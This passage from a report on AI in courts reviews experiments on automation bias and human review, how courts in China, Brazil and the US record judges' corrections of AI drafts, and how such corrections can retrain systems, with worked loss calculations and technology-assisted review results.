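Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals did often reject the advice, but this conclusion understates the AI's influence, since even weak compliance reversed the direction of gender discrimination. The pay scheme made it profitable to follow the discriminatory AI, so some participants may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of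 fairness.

Reviewers' general attitudes to AI also affect their accuracy. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who disliked AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked them, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't show that courts should choose sceptics as reviewers, because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, which favoured workers inclined to reject them. With a tool that is wrong 7% of the time, the same suspicion could spoil more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

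### Which remedies worked

#### Deciding first and forced pauses

A forced pause makes a person think before accepting advice. Buçinca and colleagues tried several versions, including one in which workers had to wait for the AI's suggestion and another in which they had to answer before seeing it. The table compares the workers from all these versions, as one group, with the other workers.

| | No AI | AI with plain explanation | AI with forced thinking |
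|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking helped people reject wrong advice but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% with the plain explanation to about 67% with forced thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also point out that people in the experiment relied less on both wrong and right advice. A court might accept this tradeoff if it considered missing an error much worse than rejecting correct advice.

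Agudo and colleagues later got less encouraging results. Deciding first improved people's first judgment but not their final one. Their paper also cites an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. Those who predicted before seeing an algorithm's estimate, and again afterward, were more accurate than those who saw the estimate first or not at all.

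So deciding first reliably protects only the initial view. A court could still record that view and use it for the blind comparison described earlier.

Giving people more time has better support, but the evidence comes only from the 47 workers in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They could not move on until the time ran out, so the extra time was also a forced pause. Each decision took two and a half times as long. A court that made attorneys spend ten minutes on a default judgment instead of four would need many more attorneys or would decide far fewer cases.

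#### The work needed to make a correction

Some systems require extra work from people who disagree with the AI. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and let the other half just mark it wrong. Those who had to type the value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

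The extra work therefore made people less inclined to disagree, but not much better or worse at judging. Some Chinese judges must explain every departure from the system, and that requirement could have a similar effect. Asking for a short reason for approvals too would even out the effort, but Beck and colleagues did not test that.

The study offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying and not understood the definitions well enough to do better.

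#### Citations and warnings

Links to the original page make a claim easier to check, and accuracy improved in Los Angeles when students received recommendations with citations. But the students used either the whole tool or no tool, so the improvement can't be attributed to the links. Citations also do little to reveal omissions, because the missing fact is on a page the tool did not cite.

An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues suggests that warnings may do little to reduce reliance on a discriminatory AI. They told professionals using the generic, discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that relying on it would not. Both groups followed the advice to the same extent. The experiment didn't isolate the warning's effect, because nobody used the generic AI without it. A warning that named a specific mistake might also work better.

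Telling people a tool's error rate may make them rely on it less, perhaps even when its advice is good. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted reoffending, then saw the estimate of a program they knew was right 68% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Agudo and colleagues suspect that the error rate made people cautious, though participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the program's.

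#### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors could train reviewers as well as test them, if someone tells the reviewers afterwards what they missed. Experiments in which ordinary people predicted reoffending without AI offer some indirect support. Participants did fairly well when they learned straight away whether each prediction was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback, but they consider the feedback unrealistic because a judge may wait months to learn how a defendant behaved. Reviewers could get feedback on a planted error immediately, because whoever planted it already knows the right answer.

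The comparison is between separate studies with different participants, and predicting an outcome is a different task from checking a draft. Still, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, so they could not judge how their decisions had turned out. Feedback on planted errors would also have to cover the kinds that are hard to spot, because practice on wrong digits may not help reviewers catch the rule-based mistakes that workers in Beck and colleagues' study usually missed.

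#### A second reviewer

In principle, a second reviewer can help a lot. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But they also spoil more correct outputs, nearly 4% if each spoils 2%.

The calculation fails if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make them look more accurate than they are, since the suggestion may have misled them all. Seeing both the AI's answer and a colleague's approval can sway a second reviewer, so it would be safer for them to decide before seeing either.

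Agudo and colleagues recommend a different order, in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles any disagreement. The last step might be needed because many participants in their experiments abandoned a correct judgment after seeing the AI's wrong one, but the experiments did not include that step. It also matters which cases go to the second reviewer. RisCanvi's rule sends modified assessments to another person. That person may catch harmful overrides but can't catch errors that the first official approved.

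#### Training

Training can mean a course on using AI or years of learning the underlying work. The targeted course in Pakistan changed what judges asked JudgeGPT to do, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped judges spot errors. A little evidence on professional training comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among the less advanced. The sample is too small to rely on the exact figure, and a short course on automation bias would not provide the extra years of radiology training that the more advanced residents had.

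### Whether the results apply to judges

Judges know far more law than the people in these experiments. Only 12 of the 150 participants in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment reported any work or study connected with justice. The researchers defend using members of the public by citing earlier findings that laypeople and professionals behave alike with such tools, but the radiology results suggest that expertise makes a difference. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists got 45.5% of mammograms right when the AI was wrong, more than twice the rate of inexperienced ones but well below the 82.3% they got right when the AI was right.

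Legal training also doesn't remove the biases behind these errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which professional judges or jurors showed anchoring, favoured evidence for what they already believed, and treated members of other groups differently. They also describe a study of judges' bail decisions in invented cases, where a simple rule using two factors best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. Judges who say they weigh everything in the file may rely on much less of it, which would lead them to overlook many errors.

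The duty to give public reasons is harder to assess. Unlike online workers, who only click a button, a judge may have to defend the decision in writing and on appeal. Having to write reasons could lead the judge to recheck the evidence, but it may help less if an AI drafts them, as in Shenzhen, or if the judge has to explain only the decisions that depart from the system's output.

Caseload probably makes it harder for judges to catch errors. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent nearly a minute on each figure and had one table to look at. An attorney in Los Angeles has less than 20 seconds for each requirement and a file of about 55 pages. The laboratory percentages are unlikely to hold in such a court, but the effect of time pressure probably will, since an attorney who never opens a page can't apply any expertise to it.

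## How courts record judges' corrections

What the court stores when a judge catches an error determines what developers can learn from it. Suppose a drafting assistant writes an order granting a default judgment to a creditor who sued in February 2025. The order gives 12 March 2021 as the date of the debtor's last payment, so the four-year time limit for suing would run out on 12 March 2025. The judge finds on page 31 of the account statement that the last payment came a year earlier. The limit therefore ran out in March 2024, and the judge refuses to grant the judgment.

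The court could record this correction in at least six ways:

| Form of record | What the court stores | Extra work for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare override | The draft granted judgment, the judge refused it | None |
| Override with written reasons | The refusal, plus "out of time, last payment March 2020, page 31" | A sentence or more for each departure |
| Choice on a checklist | "Claim in time" changed from "Satisfied" to "Not Satisfied" | A click for each requirement |
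| Edited draft | The assistant's version and the judge's version | None beyond the editing |
| Error report | A message to the developers about the wrong date | A separate form |
| Labelling by court staff | "Last payment 12 March 2020, page 31", from someone who has not seen the draft | None, but staff must read the file |

### What developers learn from each form

Developers learn least from a bare override. They know that the judge disagreed with the outcome, but the cause could be any of the legal requirements or something never in the file. A log of bare overrides also misses errors that don't change the outcome. If the creditor had sued in 2023, the claim would have been in time on either date. The judge would have granted the request, and the log would show agreement with a draft that had the wrong date.

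If a judge's written reason for a correction cites a specific page, developers can check whether the software fetched the wrong page or misread the right one, which need different repairs. But a busy judge may write only "time-barred", and someone has to read and sort thousands of such notes before anyone can use them.

Checklist answers need much less sorting, because each one is already a label for a single question. They also record the requirements on which the judge agreed with the system. But they don't show why the system was wrong, and they leave out anything that isn't on the list, such as a misspelt name. An unchanged "Satisfied" is also ambiguous, because the judge may have checked that requirement or never looked at it.

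An edited draft preserves the exact words the judge wanted, but it mixes corrections with preferences. A judge might make 40 changes, two to fix the date and the conclusion and 38 to alter the style. Software that compares the versions will list all 40 without distinguishing between them. If the judge throws the draft away and writes a new order, which is likely when the outcome changes, the comparison will show only that almost everything is different. A court could learn more from edited drafts by asking judges to tick the changes that correct an error.

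Error reports suit problems that other ways of recording corrections handle badly, such as a missing fact or a link that opens the wrong document. But filing a report doesn't affect the current case, so judges probably report only a few of the errors they notice. The system could therefore be making many more errors than the number of reports suggests.

Staff labelling is the only one of the six methods that records the right date even if the judge missed the error. But at the pace of Worledge and colleagues' research assistants, having three people label each of 1,000 cases would take about 700 hours. The labels also don't record how the judge reasoned.

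Whichever form a court chooses, it also has to decide whose corrections to record. If a research attorney fixes a wrong date before the judge sees the draft, a record of the judge's changes won't show the error.

### China's smart courts

In 2022 journalists reported that Chinese judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing any recommendation they rejected, but the article they drew on doesn't support this. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Xu Jianfeng of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, describes how China connected its courts' software. Its English text contains neither requirement. The requirements may exist in other rules or in particular courts, so the reports aren't necessarily wrong. If they applied nationally, China would have a very large collection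 of rejected recommendations with judges' reasons for rejecting them.

Courts across the country probably don't all treat corrections the same way. According to the article, each court pays for and manages its own systems, and the national network links tens of thousands of them.

Xu and colleagues describe tools that recommend similar cases and legal provisions, help write judicial documents, and check them for errors. They call this checking "intelligent error correction"; the term does not refer to judges correcting the software. They also mention large-scale manual tagging of court data, which developers combine with machine learning to build a shared store of legal knowledge. They don't say who does the tagging or whether the taggers see what judges changed.

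The network's managers review hundreds of indicators every month, look for problems and upgrade the systems. The indicators that Xu and colleagues discuss include visits to the public judgments website, the average time between system failures, and the accuracy of speech recognition for provincial accents. None of them measures how often judges reject a recommendation. A fault that raised the failure rate could therefore show up within a month, but the article doesn't describe how a judge's correction of a date could lead to a change in the software.

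For the national language model, FaXin, there is a published list of training sources. Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, names four databases:

- a public collection of almost 160 million judicial decisions
- a smaller collection of selected and edited cases
- a library of laws, cases and academic writing
- an internal service that gives court staff guidance on applying the law

Judges' corrections are not on the list, but they could still reach the model indirectly. If a judge fixes a wrong limitation date in the model's draft and signs the judgment, the court may publish it, and developers may train a later version of the model on it. But the published judgment doesn't show that the draft had the date wrong, so developers would gain one more correct judgment among millions without learning what mistake the model had made.

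Shanghai's 206 System, which helps judges check evidence and suggests sentences in criminal cases, got much of its expert input before launch. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that courts, prosecutors and police assigned more than 400 officials to advise roughly 300 staff at the technology company iFlyTek on the legal standards behind the software. Experts who work with developers can explain why an answer is wrong, which is often unclear from a log of overrides. But they can't foresee every mistake that judges will encounter once the system is in use.

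A platform at the Jiangsu High People's Court automatically predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the sentence the judge imposed, and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. The resulting record is more detailed than a bare override because it includes the size of the disagreement, but it can't show whether the prediction or the judge's sentence was wrong. The School's description doesn't cover who sees the warnings or whether developers use them to improve the predictions.

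### VICTOR and Sinapses in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court developed VICTOR, a tool to sort appeals by the constitutional issues they raise. The National Council of Justice lets courts store and share AI models through a platform called Sinapses.

Correcting a sorting tool like VICTOR would naturally mean changing the category it assigned. If the tool assigned an appeal to a tax issue and a clerk moved it to a pensions issue, the new category could serve as a label, provided the court also kept the old one. One can't tell from these functions alone whether the Supreme Court keeps such changes, who sees them, or whether and how soon they alter the model.

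If courts share a model, a correction made for one court could reach all of them, whether or not the correction is right. Ferrari and colleagues credit Brazil's courts with strong central leadership and a common commitment to digital records. Both would make it easier to gather corrections from many courts, but neither is evidence that anyone does so.

### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body, gives the most detailed public description of how a human reviewer's corrections enter the process. In arbitration, the parties agree to have an arbitrator decide their dispute privately instead of going to court. The AAA's AI Arbitrator handles construction disputes between two parties who both choose to use it, based on documents alone.

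A case contains several opportunities to correct the software, which the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out:

1. The AI summarises each party's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the party confirms or edits the summary.
2. The AI writes summaries of the whole case and a timeline, and the parties comment on them for the arbitrator.
3. The AI summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits these summaries.
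4. The AI analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

The arbitrator gives feedback at the fourth step, before the AI writes the award. If the AI had miscalculated a limitation date in its analysis, the arbitrator could point this out, and the draft might then use the right date. That correction would change the output in this case but wouldn't necessarily change the model for the next one.

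The parties could also catch a wrong date if it appeared in the timeline, and the party it harmed would have a strong reason to look. The AAA doesn't show them the analysis or the draft award, so only the arbitrator could catch a wrong date that first appeared in either of those before the award became final.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give the parties ten business days to request correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors in an award. The arbitrator can't otherwise change the decision on a claim. A mistake in counting four years might qualify for correction. Accepting the wrong payment as the last one would probably be a mistake of fact, which this procedure doesn't reopen.

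The same rules let the arbitrator approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, but contain no clause on storing those edits or using them for training. They provide for confidentiality and "limited and secure" AI access to case data, which restricts reuse without clearly ruling it out. A party may request copies of documents stored on the platform, except those the AAA considers privileged or confidential, but the rules don't specify whether earlier drafts are stored.

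Human corrections changed the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator before its launch. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) says the association trained the AI on real construction awards and refined it through "expert human calibration". *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says the training material was arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases. *The AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Troutman, describes the refinement as expert-labelled examples. This resembles labelling by court staff, although neither law firm's account shows whether the experts saw the AI's answer first.

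The AAA also has a committee that oversees the model's outputs. The AAA doesn't state whether the committee sees arbitrators' edits in live cases, or whether those edits later change the model or its instructions. The only human corrections known to have shaped the model were therefore made during its development, and corrections in live cases have no known effect beyond the award.

### The Learned Hand pilots

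The start-up Learned Hand makes a drafting assistant for courts. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County and Riverside County courts, two of California's largest, are testing it. The company says it tests the tool for bias and accuracy but has not published results.

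The year-long Los Angeles pilot started in February 2026 with about six civil judges and covers certain civil motions, according to Wu's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (KFI AM 640, 2026). Judges can ask the tool legal questions and have it draft rulings that they then edit. The most obvious way to record their corrections would be to keep both the tool's draft and the judge's edited version. Wu doesn't report whether the court or the company keeps both, who would see them, or whether they would affect later drafts.

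Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it could act on a judge's correction without altering those models. If a judge corrected a wrong limitation date, for example, Learned Hand might add an instruction to check the account statement before calculating any deadline, and that instruction could quickly apply for every judge who uses the tool. The published accounts do not establish that Learned Hand uses judges' edits in this way.

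KFI AM 640 also mentions that the software can use samples from a judge. If a court added corrected rulings to those samples, a correction could influence that judge's later drafts without any training. It might affect only that judge's drafts, in which case other judges would keep getting the wrong date.

In Riverside County, research attorneys are the main users of the AI tool. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, reports that attorneys in civil and probate cases use it mostly for memos that help judges decide. The attorneys probably make many corrections before a judge reads the memo, so a record limited to judges' edits could make the tool look more accurate than it is.

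The contracts could specify what happens to judges' corrections. Riverside's is worth $10,000, while Los Angeles's is worth about $314,000 and includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the Los Angeles court will assess accuracy, transparency and usefulness before any wider rollout. To measure accuracy, the court will need some record of the tool's mistakes, and a count of judges' edits would not be enough.

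Wu reports that Florida's 14th Circuit Court is testing AI tools on both old and active cases. Old cases make it easy to collect corrections, because staff can compare a new draft with the order the judge signed at the time, and an error in the draft harms no party. But the signed order may also be wrong, so staff would still have to check the case file when the two differ.

### Why a duty to explain can discourage corrections

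Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they depart from a draft makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. If an explanation takes two minutes, an attorney with four minutes for a default judgment would spend half of that time justifying the change to the limitation date, but could approve the draft with a click. Having to type just one number made workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment reject fewer figures.

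The missing corrections also distort what developers learn. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, judges might notice 60 of the errors but write up only the 40 clearest, because the other 20 don't seem worth an argument. Developers who count the logged corrections would then estimate an error rate of 4% instead of the true 10%. The approvals would also include 60 wrong outputs that developers couldn't distinguish from the right ones.

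A duty to explain departures from the system's recommendation might still improve decisions in a court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, if judges dropped the departures they had no good reason for. But it could also deter a judge who is short of time from departing when they have noticed a threat to a witness.

If judges could record a disagreement with a single click and an optional note, disagreeing would be almost as easy as agreeing. They would probably record more disagreements, but developers would know less about each one. A court could ask for full reasons in a small random sample of cases, including approvals, so that judges could not avoid writing reasons by agreeing with the system.

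### Using the log to monitor judges

A log that connects each correction to a judge's name can also be used as a personnel record. In China, the alerts that Ferrari and colleagues describe are already used in judges' performance reviews. If a judge approves a wrong recommendation to avoid an alert, developers may take the approval as evidence that the system was right.

Sprick suggests that judges might also agree too readily because it is comforting to let AI share responsibility for a difficult or politically sensitive decision. Monitoring would strengthen that temptation, because a judge who departs from the system bears the responsibility alone and on record.

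The courts have good reason to keep such logs. The Supreme People's Court's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), an opinion on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in courts, lists clean justice and better judicial management among its aims. The Blavatnik School of Government's summary of the opinion lists tools that warn of unusual decisions, inspect irregularities and help prevent corruption. A bribed judge might give a defendant two years when similar defendants get five. Each judgment could look reasonable on its own, and comparing many cases might be the only way to notice the pattern.

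Logs can also help the parties and protect honest judges. If a signed order contains the wrong limitation date, a court that kept the draft can tell whether the software or the judge introduced it. The Supreme People's Court wants the results of AI tools to be traceable, and affirms that judges have the right to decide and that users may decline AI assistance. These principles are guidance, and the School notes that they aren't enforceable.

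A high override rate is not evidence that a judge is careless, just as an unusual sentence is not evidence of corruption. The judge with the most departures may have the hardest cases or may be the only one opening the account statements. Somebody has to read the files to find out. A court that disciplines judges based only on their override rates will punish some of the reviewers who are most useful to its developers.

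Removing judges' names would reduce that danger but make the log useless for finding a bribed judge. A court could give developers the corrections without names and let a disciplinary body see the names only when there is separate evidence of misconduct. Judges who didn't trust the court to keep the two uses separate would still have a reason to leave doubtful corrections out of the log.

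## How a system learns from corrections and what gains have been measured

A judge's correction affects later cases only if developers change the system. The debt case from the previous section, in which the drafting assistant got the date of the last payment wrong by a year, illustrates how they might do this.

### From one correction to a new version

Developers first need a record that lets them reconstruct what happened:

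| Part of the record | In the debt case |
|---|---|
| Input | The filings, the pages that the search fetched, and the assistant's instructions |
| System's output | "The last payment was on 12 March 2021, so the claim is in time." |
| Judge's version | "The last payment was on 12 March 2020, so the claim is out of time." |
| Reason | The date on page 31 of the account statement |
| Version | The model, instructions and search software that produced the draft |

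The input shows whether the model received page 31. If it didn't, the search failed, and training the model to write better paragraphs won't help. The version number lets developers check whether they have since fixed the fault.

Next, developers remove the records and personal details they shouldn't use. They must remove names and account numbers because a language model can sometimes reproduce text from its training. Replacing the debtor's name with a placeholder keeps the useful part of the correction, but a sealed file may have to be removed entirely. Developers also remove doubtful records, including those where a second lawyer disagrees with the judge, or where the judge relied on something a party said at the hearing, which the model could not have known.

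Before training, developers set some cases aside for the held-out test. A company that buys debts may file hundreds of nearly identical requests, so all of its cases should go either into training or into the test. Otherwise the model could do well on the test just because it saw that company's forms in training.

After training, developers run the old and new versions on the same held-out cases and compare both with independent labels. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, warn that lawyers often lack independent labels when they test software that searches documents for a lawsuit. The same people's decisions train the software, determine when to stop searching, and then serve as the correct answers in the test.

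Three further checks come from research on model editing, which inserts particular facts or answers into an existing model. *AUTOLAW* (2025) lists them as reliability, generality and locality. In the debt case, reliability would mean that the new version gets the date right in this file. Generality would mean that it also gets the date right when another creditor words the statement differently. Locality would mean that its answers about the debtor's address do not change.

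The test also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. If the old version gets 7% of 168 cases wrong and the new one gets 5% wrong, the difference is about 12 errors against 8, which could easily be due to chance.

If the new version passes, a court can release it to a few judges first. Developers keep the old version so they can switch back quickly if an audit finds new errors. Switching back doesn't correct orders that judges have already signed, but the version numbers show which orders to recheck.

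### What training does with the judge's paragraph

Training changes the model's numbers so as to reduce a loss, a figure that is high when the model is unlikely to produce the texts it should. The simplest loss for corrections is a weighted supervised loss:

supervised loss = − Σ w log p(y | x)

- x is the input, such as the filings and the instructions.
- y is the corrected output, here the judge's paragraph.
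- p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly y after reading x. The model writes piece by piece, so this is the probability of each piece, given the pieces before it, all multiplied together.
- log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the probability is 1 and falls further below zero as the probability shrinks, so the minus sign makes the loss large for unlikely texts.
- w is the weight of the record. Developers might use 1 for a correction that two lawyers have confirmed and 0.5 for one without a stated reason.
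- Σ means adding up the results for all the records.

The judge's paragraph differs from the draft in the year and the conclusion. This example assumes that the model is certain of every other word. Before training, it gives the year "2020" a probability of 10% and, after writing "2020", gives "out of time" a probability of 80%. The judge's paragraph then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and, with a weight of 1, a loss of 2.53. If training raises the two figures to 60% and 90%, the paragraph's probability rises to 0.54 and its loss drops to 0.62. A weight of 0.5 would halve both losses and therefore halve this record's influence on the changes to the model.

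The supervised loss never uses the assistant's own draft. A preference loss does, because it compares the two versions and rewards the model for favouring the judge's. A widely used one comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023:

preference loss = − log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the judge's paragraph and y⁻ is the draft. The model gives a paragraph probability p during training and gave it p₀ before training, so each fraction shows how much more or less likely the paragraph has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and converts zero to 0.5. The developers choose β, a positive number. A smaller β lets the model move further from its old behaviour.

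| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the judge's paragraph | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the draft | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Supervised loss (w = 1) | 2.53 | 0.62 |
| Preference loss (β = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Before training, both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are zero, so the preference loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After training, the judge's paragraph is 6.75 times as likely as before and the draft is 0.44 times as likely. The logarithms differ by 2.72, which becomes 0.272 when multiplied by β. Applying σ gives 0.568, so the loss falls to −log 0.568, or 0.57. The preference loss is on a different scale from the other loss, so its lower value doesn't make it better.

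A preference loss focuses on what the judge changed, which is useful when 95% of a ruling stays the same. But it depends only on the gap in likelihood between the judge's paragraph and the draft, so it can fall even if the judge's paragraph becomes less likely, as long as the draft becomes less likely by a larger factor. It also treats a change of style the same way as a change of date, unless the developers have removed the stylistic edits.

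Neither formula includes the fact that the right date is on page 31. Training on many such cases may make the model better at finding the last payment if that page is in the input. Otherwise, the model can only reduce the loss by guessing 2020 more often.

### Repairs that can work the same day

Fine-tuning makes little sense for correcting a single wrong date, because it requires many examples and a new round of testing. Developers can deliver other fixes to every judge within hours.

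If the model mistook a fee for a payment, developers could add an instruction to ignore entries marked as fees. They could also change what the search fetches. Ordinary software could calculate the deadline, so the language model only has to find the date. If the tool relied on an old version of the limitation statute, replacing the text in the source database would give it the current version from then on.

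These repairs are easier to reverse than fine-tuning, and a lawyer can read and understand an instruction. They can still cause new errors. For instance, fetching more material can distract the model. In *JUSTICE*, a 2026 experiment described below, a system for Chinese criminal cases was mostly most accurate when it received about ten articles of law, and its accuracy declined when it received more. Developers should therefore run the held-out test after changing an instruction too.

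Training is more useful for skills that are hard to put into a rule, such as recognising when a summary leaves out the reasoning that decided a case. Developers who wrote an instruction for every such mistake would soon have a long list of exceptions, some contradicting each other.

### Letting the system choose which cases to ask about

A log of corrections contains only the cases in which a judge happened to find something wrong. In active learning, the software picks the cases where a person's answer would be most useful. The person labels them, an automatic process or developers retrain the model, and the new model picks the next cases.

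There are two common ways to choose cases. Uncertainty sampling picks the hardest cases to classify, such as a debt claim that the tool rates 51% likely to be in time. Relevance sampling picks the cases most likely to belong to the category people are looking for, such as defective claims. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, cite earlier research in which uncertainty sampling generally worked better when that category was common, and relevance sampling worked well when it was rare.

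In a court, both methods could miss errors that the tool is confident about. If the tool gives a late claim a 99% chance of having been filed in time, neither method will send the claim to a lawyer. A court would also have to label some randomly chosen cases to find these errors.

### Technology-assisted review in litigation

Lawyers have used this kind of loop for years. In a lawsuit, one side can demand that the other hand over all documents on a subject, and the relevant ones may be a few thousand among a million emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses their answers to find more relevant ones.

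Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, developed a version called continuous active learning. The form they described in 2015 starts from one relevant document, or from a text based on the other side's request. The software temporarily treats 100 random documents as irrelevant, for comparison. It then ranks the whole collection and shows the top document to a lawyer as the first batch. The lawyer's answer goes into the next round of training. Each later batch is about a tenth larger than the last, and the process continues until the lawyers have found enough relevant documents.

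#### How much reading it saves

The main measurements come from Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). The paper compares three methods on eight tasks, four of them from real legal matters, with collections of about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents. The table shows how many documents lawyers would have to read, for training and review together, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

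| How the software's training documents are chosen | Fewest | Most | Average of the eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous active learning: most likely relevant | 4,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Uncertainty sampling: hardest to classify | 5,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| Random choice | 7,000 | 99,000 | 46,000 |

The figures make the second and third methods look better than they would be in practice, because they assume that training stops at the ideal moment, which the lawyers could know only in hindsight. When training with uncertainty sampling stopped after 2,000 documents, one task required reading 237,000 documents. Continuous active learning doesn't have this problem, because training and review are the same activity.

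The experiment also shows that starting from a random sample can work badly when relevant documents are rare. In one task, only 0.25% of the documents were relevant, and a random first batch of 1,000 contained two of them. Continuous active learning then needed about 637,000 documents to find 75% of the relevant ones, compared with 6,000 when it started from a keyword search. A court whose tool rarely errs could face the same difficulty if it began by labelling random outputs, since few of them would be wrong.

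*Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016), a later paper by other researchers, reports that continuous active learning had outperformed the alternatives in every controlled study up to then.

In the 2014 experiment, Cormack and Grossman simulated lawyers with answers that reviewers had recorded earlier, so the simulated reviewer made mistakes but always gave the same answer about the same document. Real reviewers are less predictable. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed experienced barristers during a major Irish lawsuit and found several unusual patterns of behaviour that might have had a significant effect if nobody had noticed and controlled them.

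#### Can the software surpass its teachers?

A more recent test involves 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. A team of junior lawyers labelled all of them, and a senior expert independently labelled a random 1,000, of which 73 were relevant. The law firm Redgrave used these labels to compare a generative AI tool with an older machine-learning tool, and reported that the generative tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the older one 64%.

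Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the comparison was uneven because the junior lawyers could reject documents selected by the older tool but not those selected by the AI tool. The older tool would find 64% and the AI tool 59.5% if the lawyers had the final say over both, or 97.2% and 88% if they had it over neither. However, reaching 97.2% would probably cost too much, because the older tool needs lawyers to label so many documents. The trade publication Legal IT Insider, in *Gen AI TAR*, gives a more favourable account of what appears to be the same study, and notes that close calls counted against the AI.

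Cormack and Grossman also trained a model on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels. They measured its agreement with the expert by dividing the number of documents that both labeled relevant by the number that at least one did. The model scored 0.361 and the junior lawyers scored 0.322. The AI tool scored 0.275 or 0.421, depending on whether its "marginal" documents counted as relevant.

A model can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training documents if their mistakes are scattered, because one wrong label has little effect when hundreds of similar documents are labeled correctly. This is encouraging for courts, since judges will also make some wrong corrections. But the gap between 0.322 and 0.361 is small for a sample with 73 relevant documents, the data come from one lawsuit, and Cormack and Grossman were assessing their own method.

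#### How far this applies to judges

Technology-assisted review is good evidence that software can learn from lawyers' answers, but those lawyers only decide whether a document falls within a request. A judge's edits to a draft ruling are harder to learn from because they mix corrections with changes of style.

The learning also takes place within a single lawsuit. The next lawsuit has a different subject, so the software has to be trained almost from scratch on what is relevant. A court's correction loop is supposed to use corrections from one debtor's case to avoid errors in another's, which is harder.

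### Training on judgments and the *JUSTICE* experiment

Some research on legal drafting measures accuracy across cases. In *JUSTICE*, Wu, Zhang and Li (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on about 2,000 Chinese criminal cases, using the supervised loss with every weight equal to 1. They tested the models on other cases from the same collection and on 500 cases from a different one.

| Model and test cases | Charges, before → after | Prison term, before → after |
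|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, same collection | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Baichuan2-7B, same collection | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, different collection | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| Baichuan2-7B, different collection | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.58 |

The score for charges combines the share of predicted charges that were right with the share of actual charges that the model found. For prison terms, a prediction of seven months scores 0.86 if the court imposed six, because the difference is one-seventh of the larger number. Most scores rose by a few hundredths, but one fell on the second collection, so a court should test a new version on more than one kind of case.

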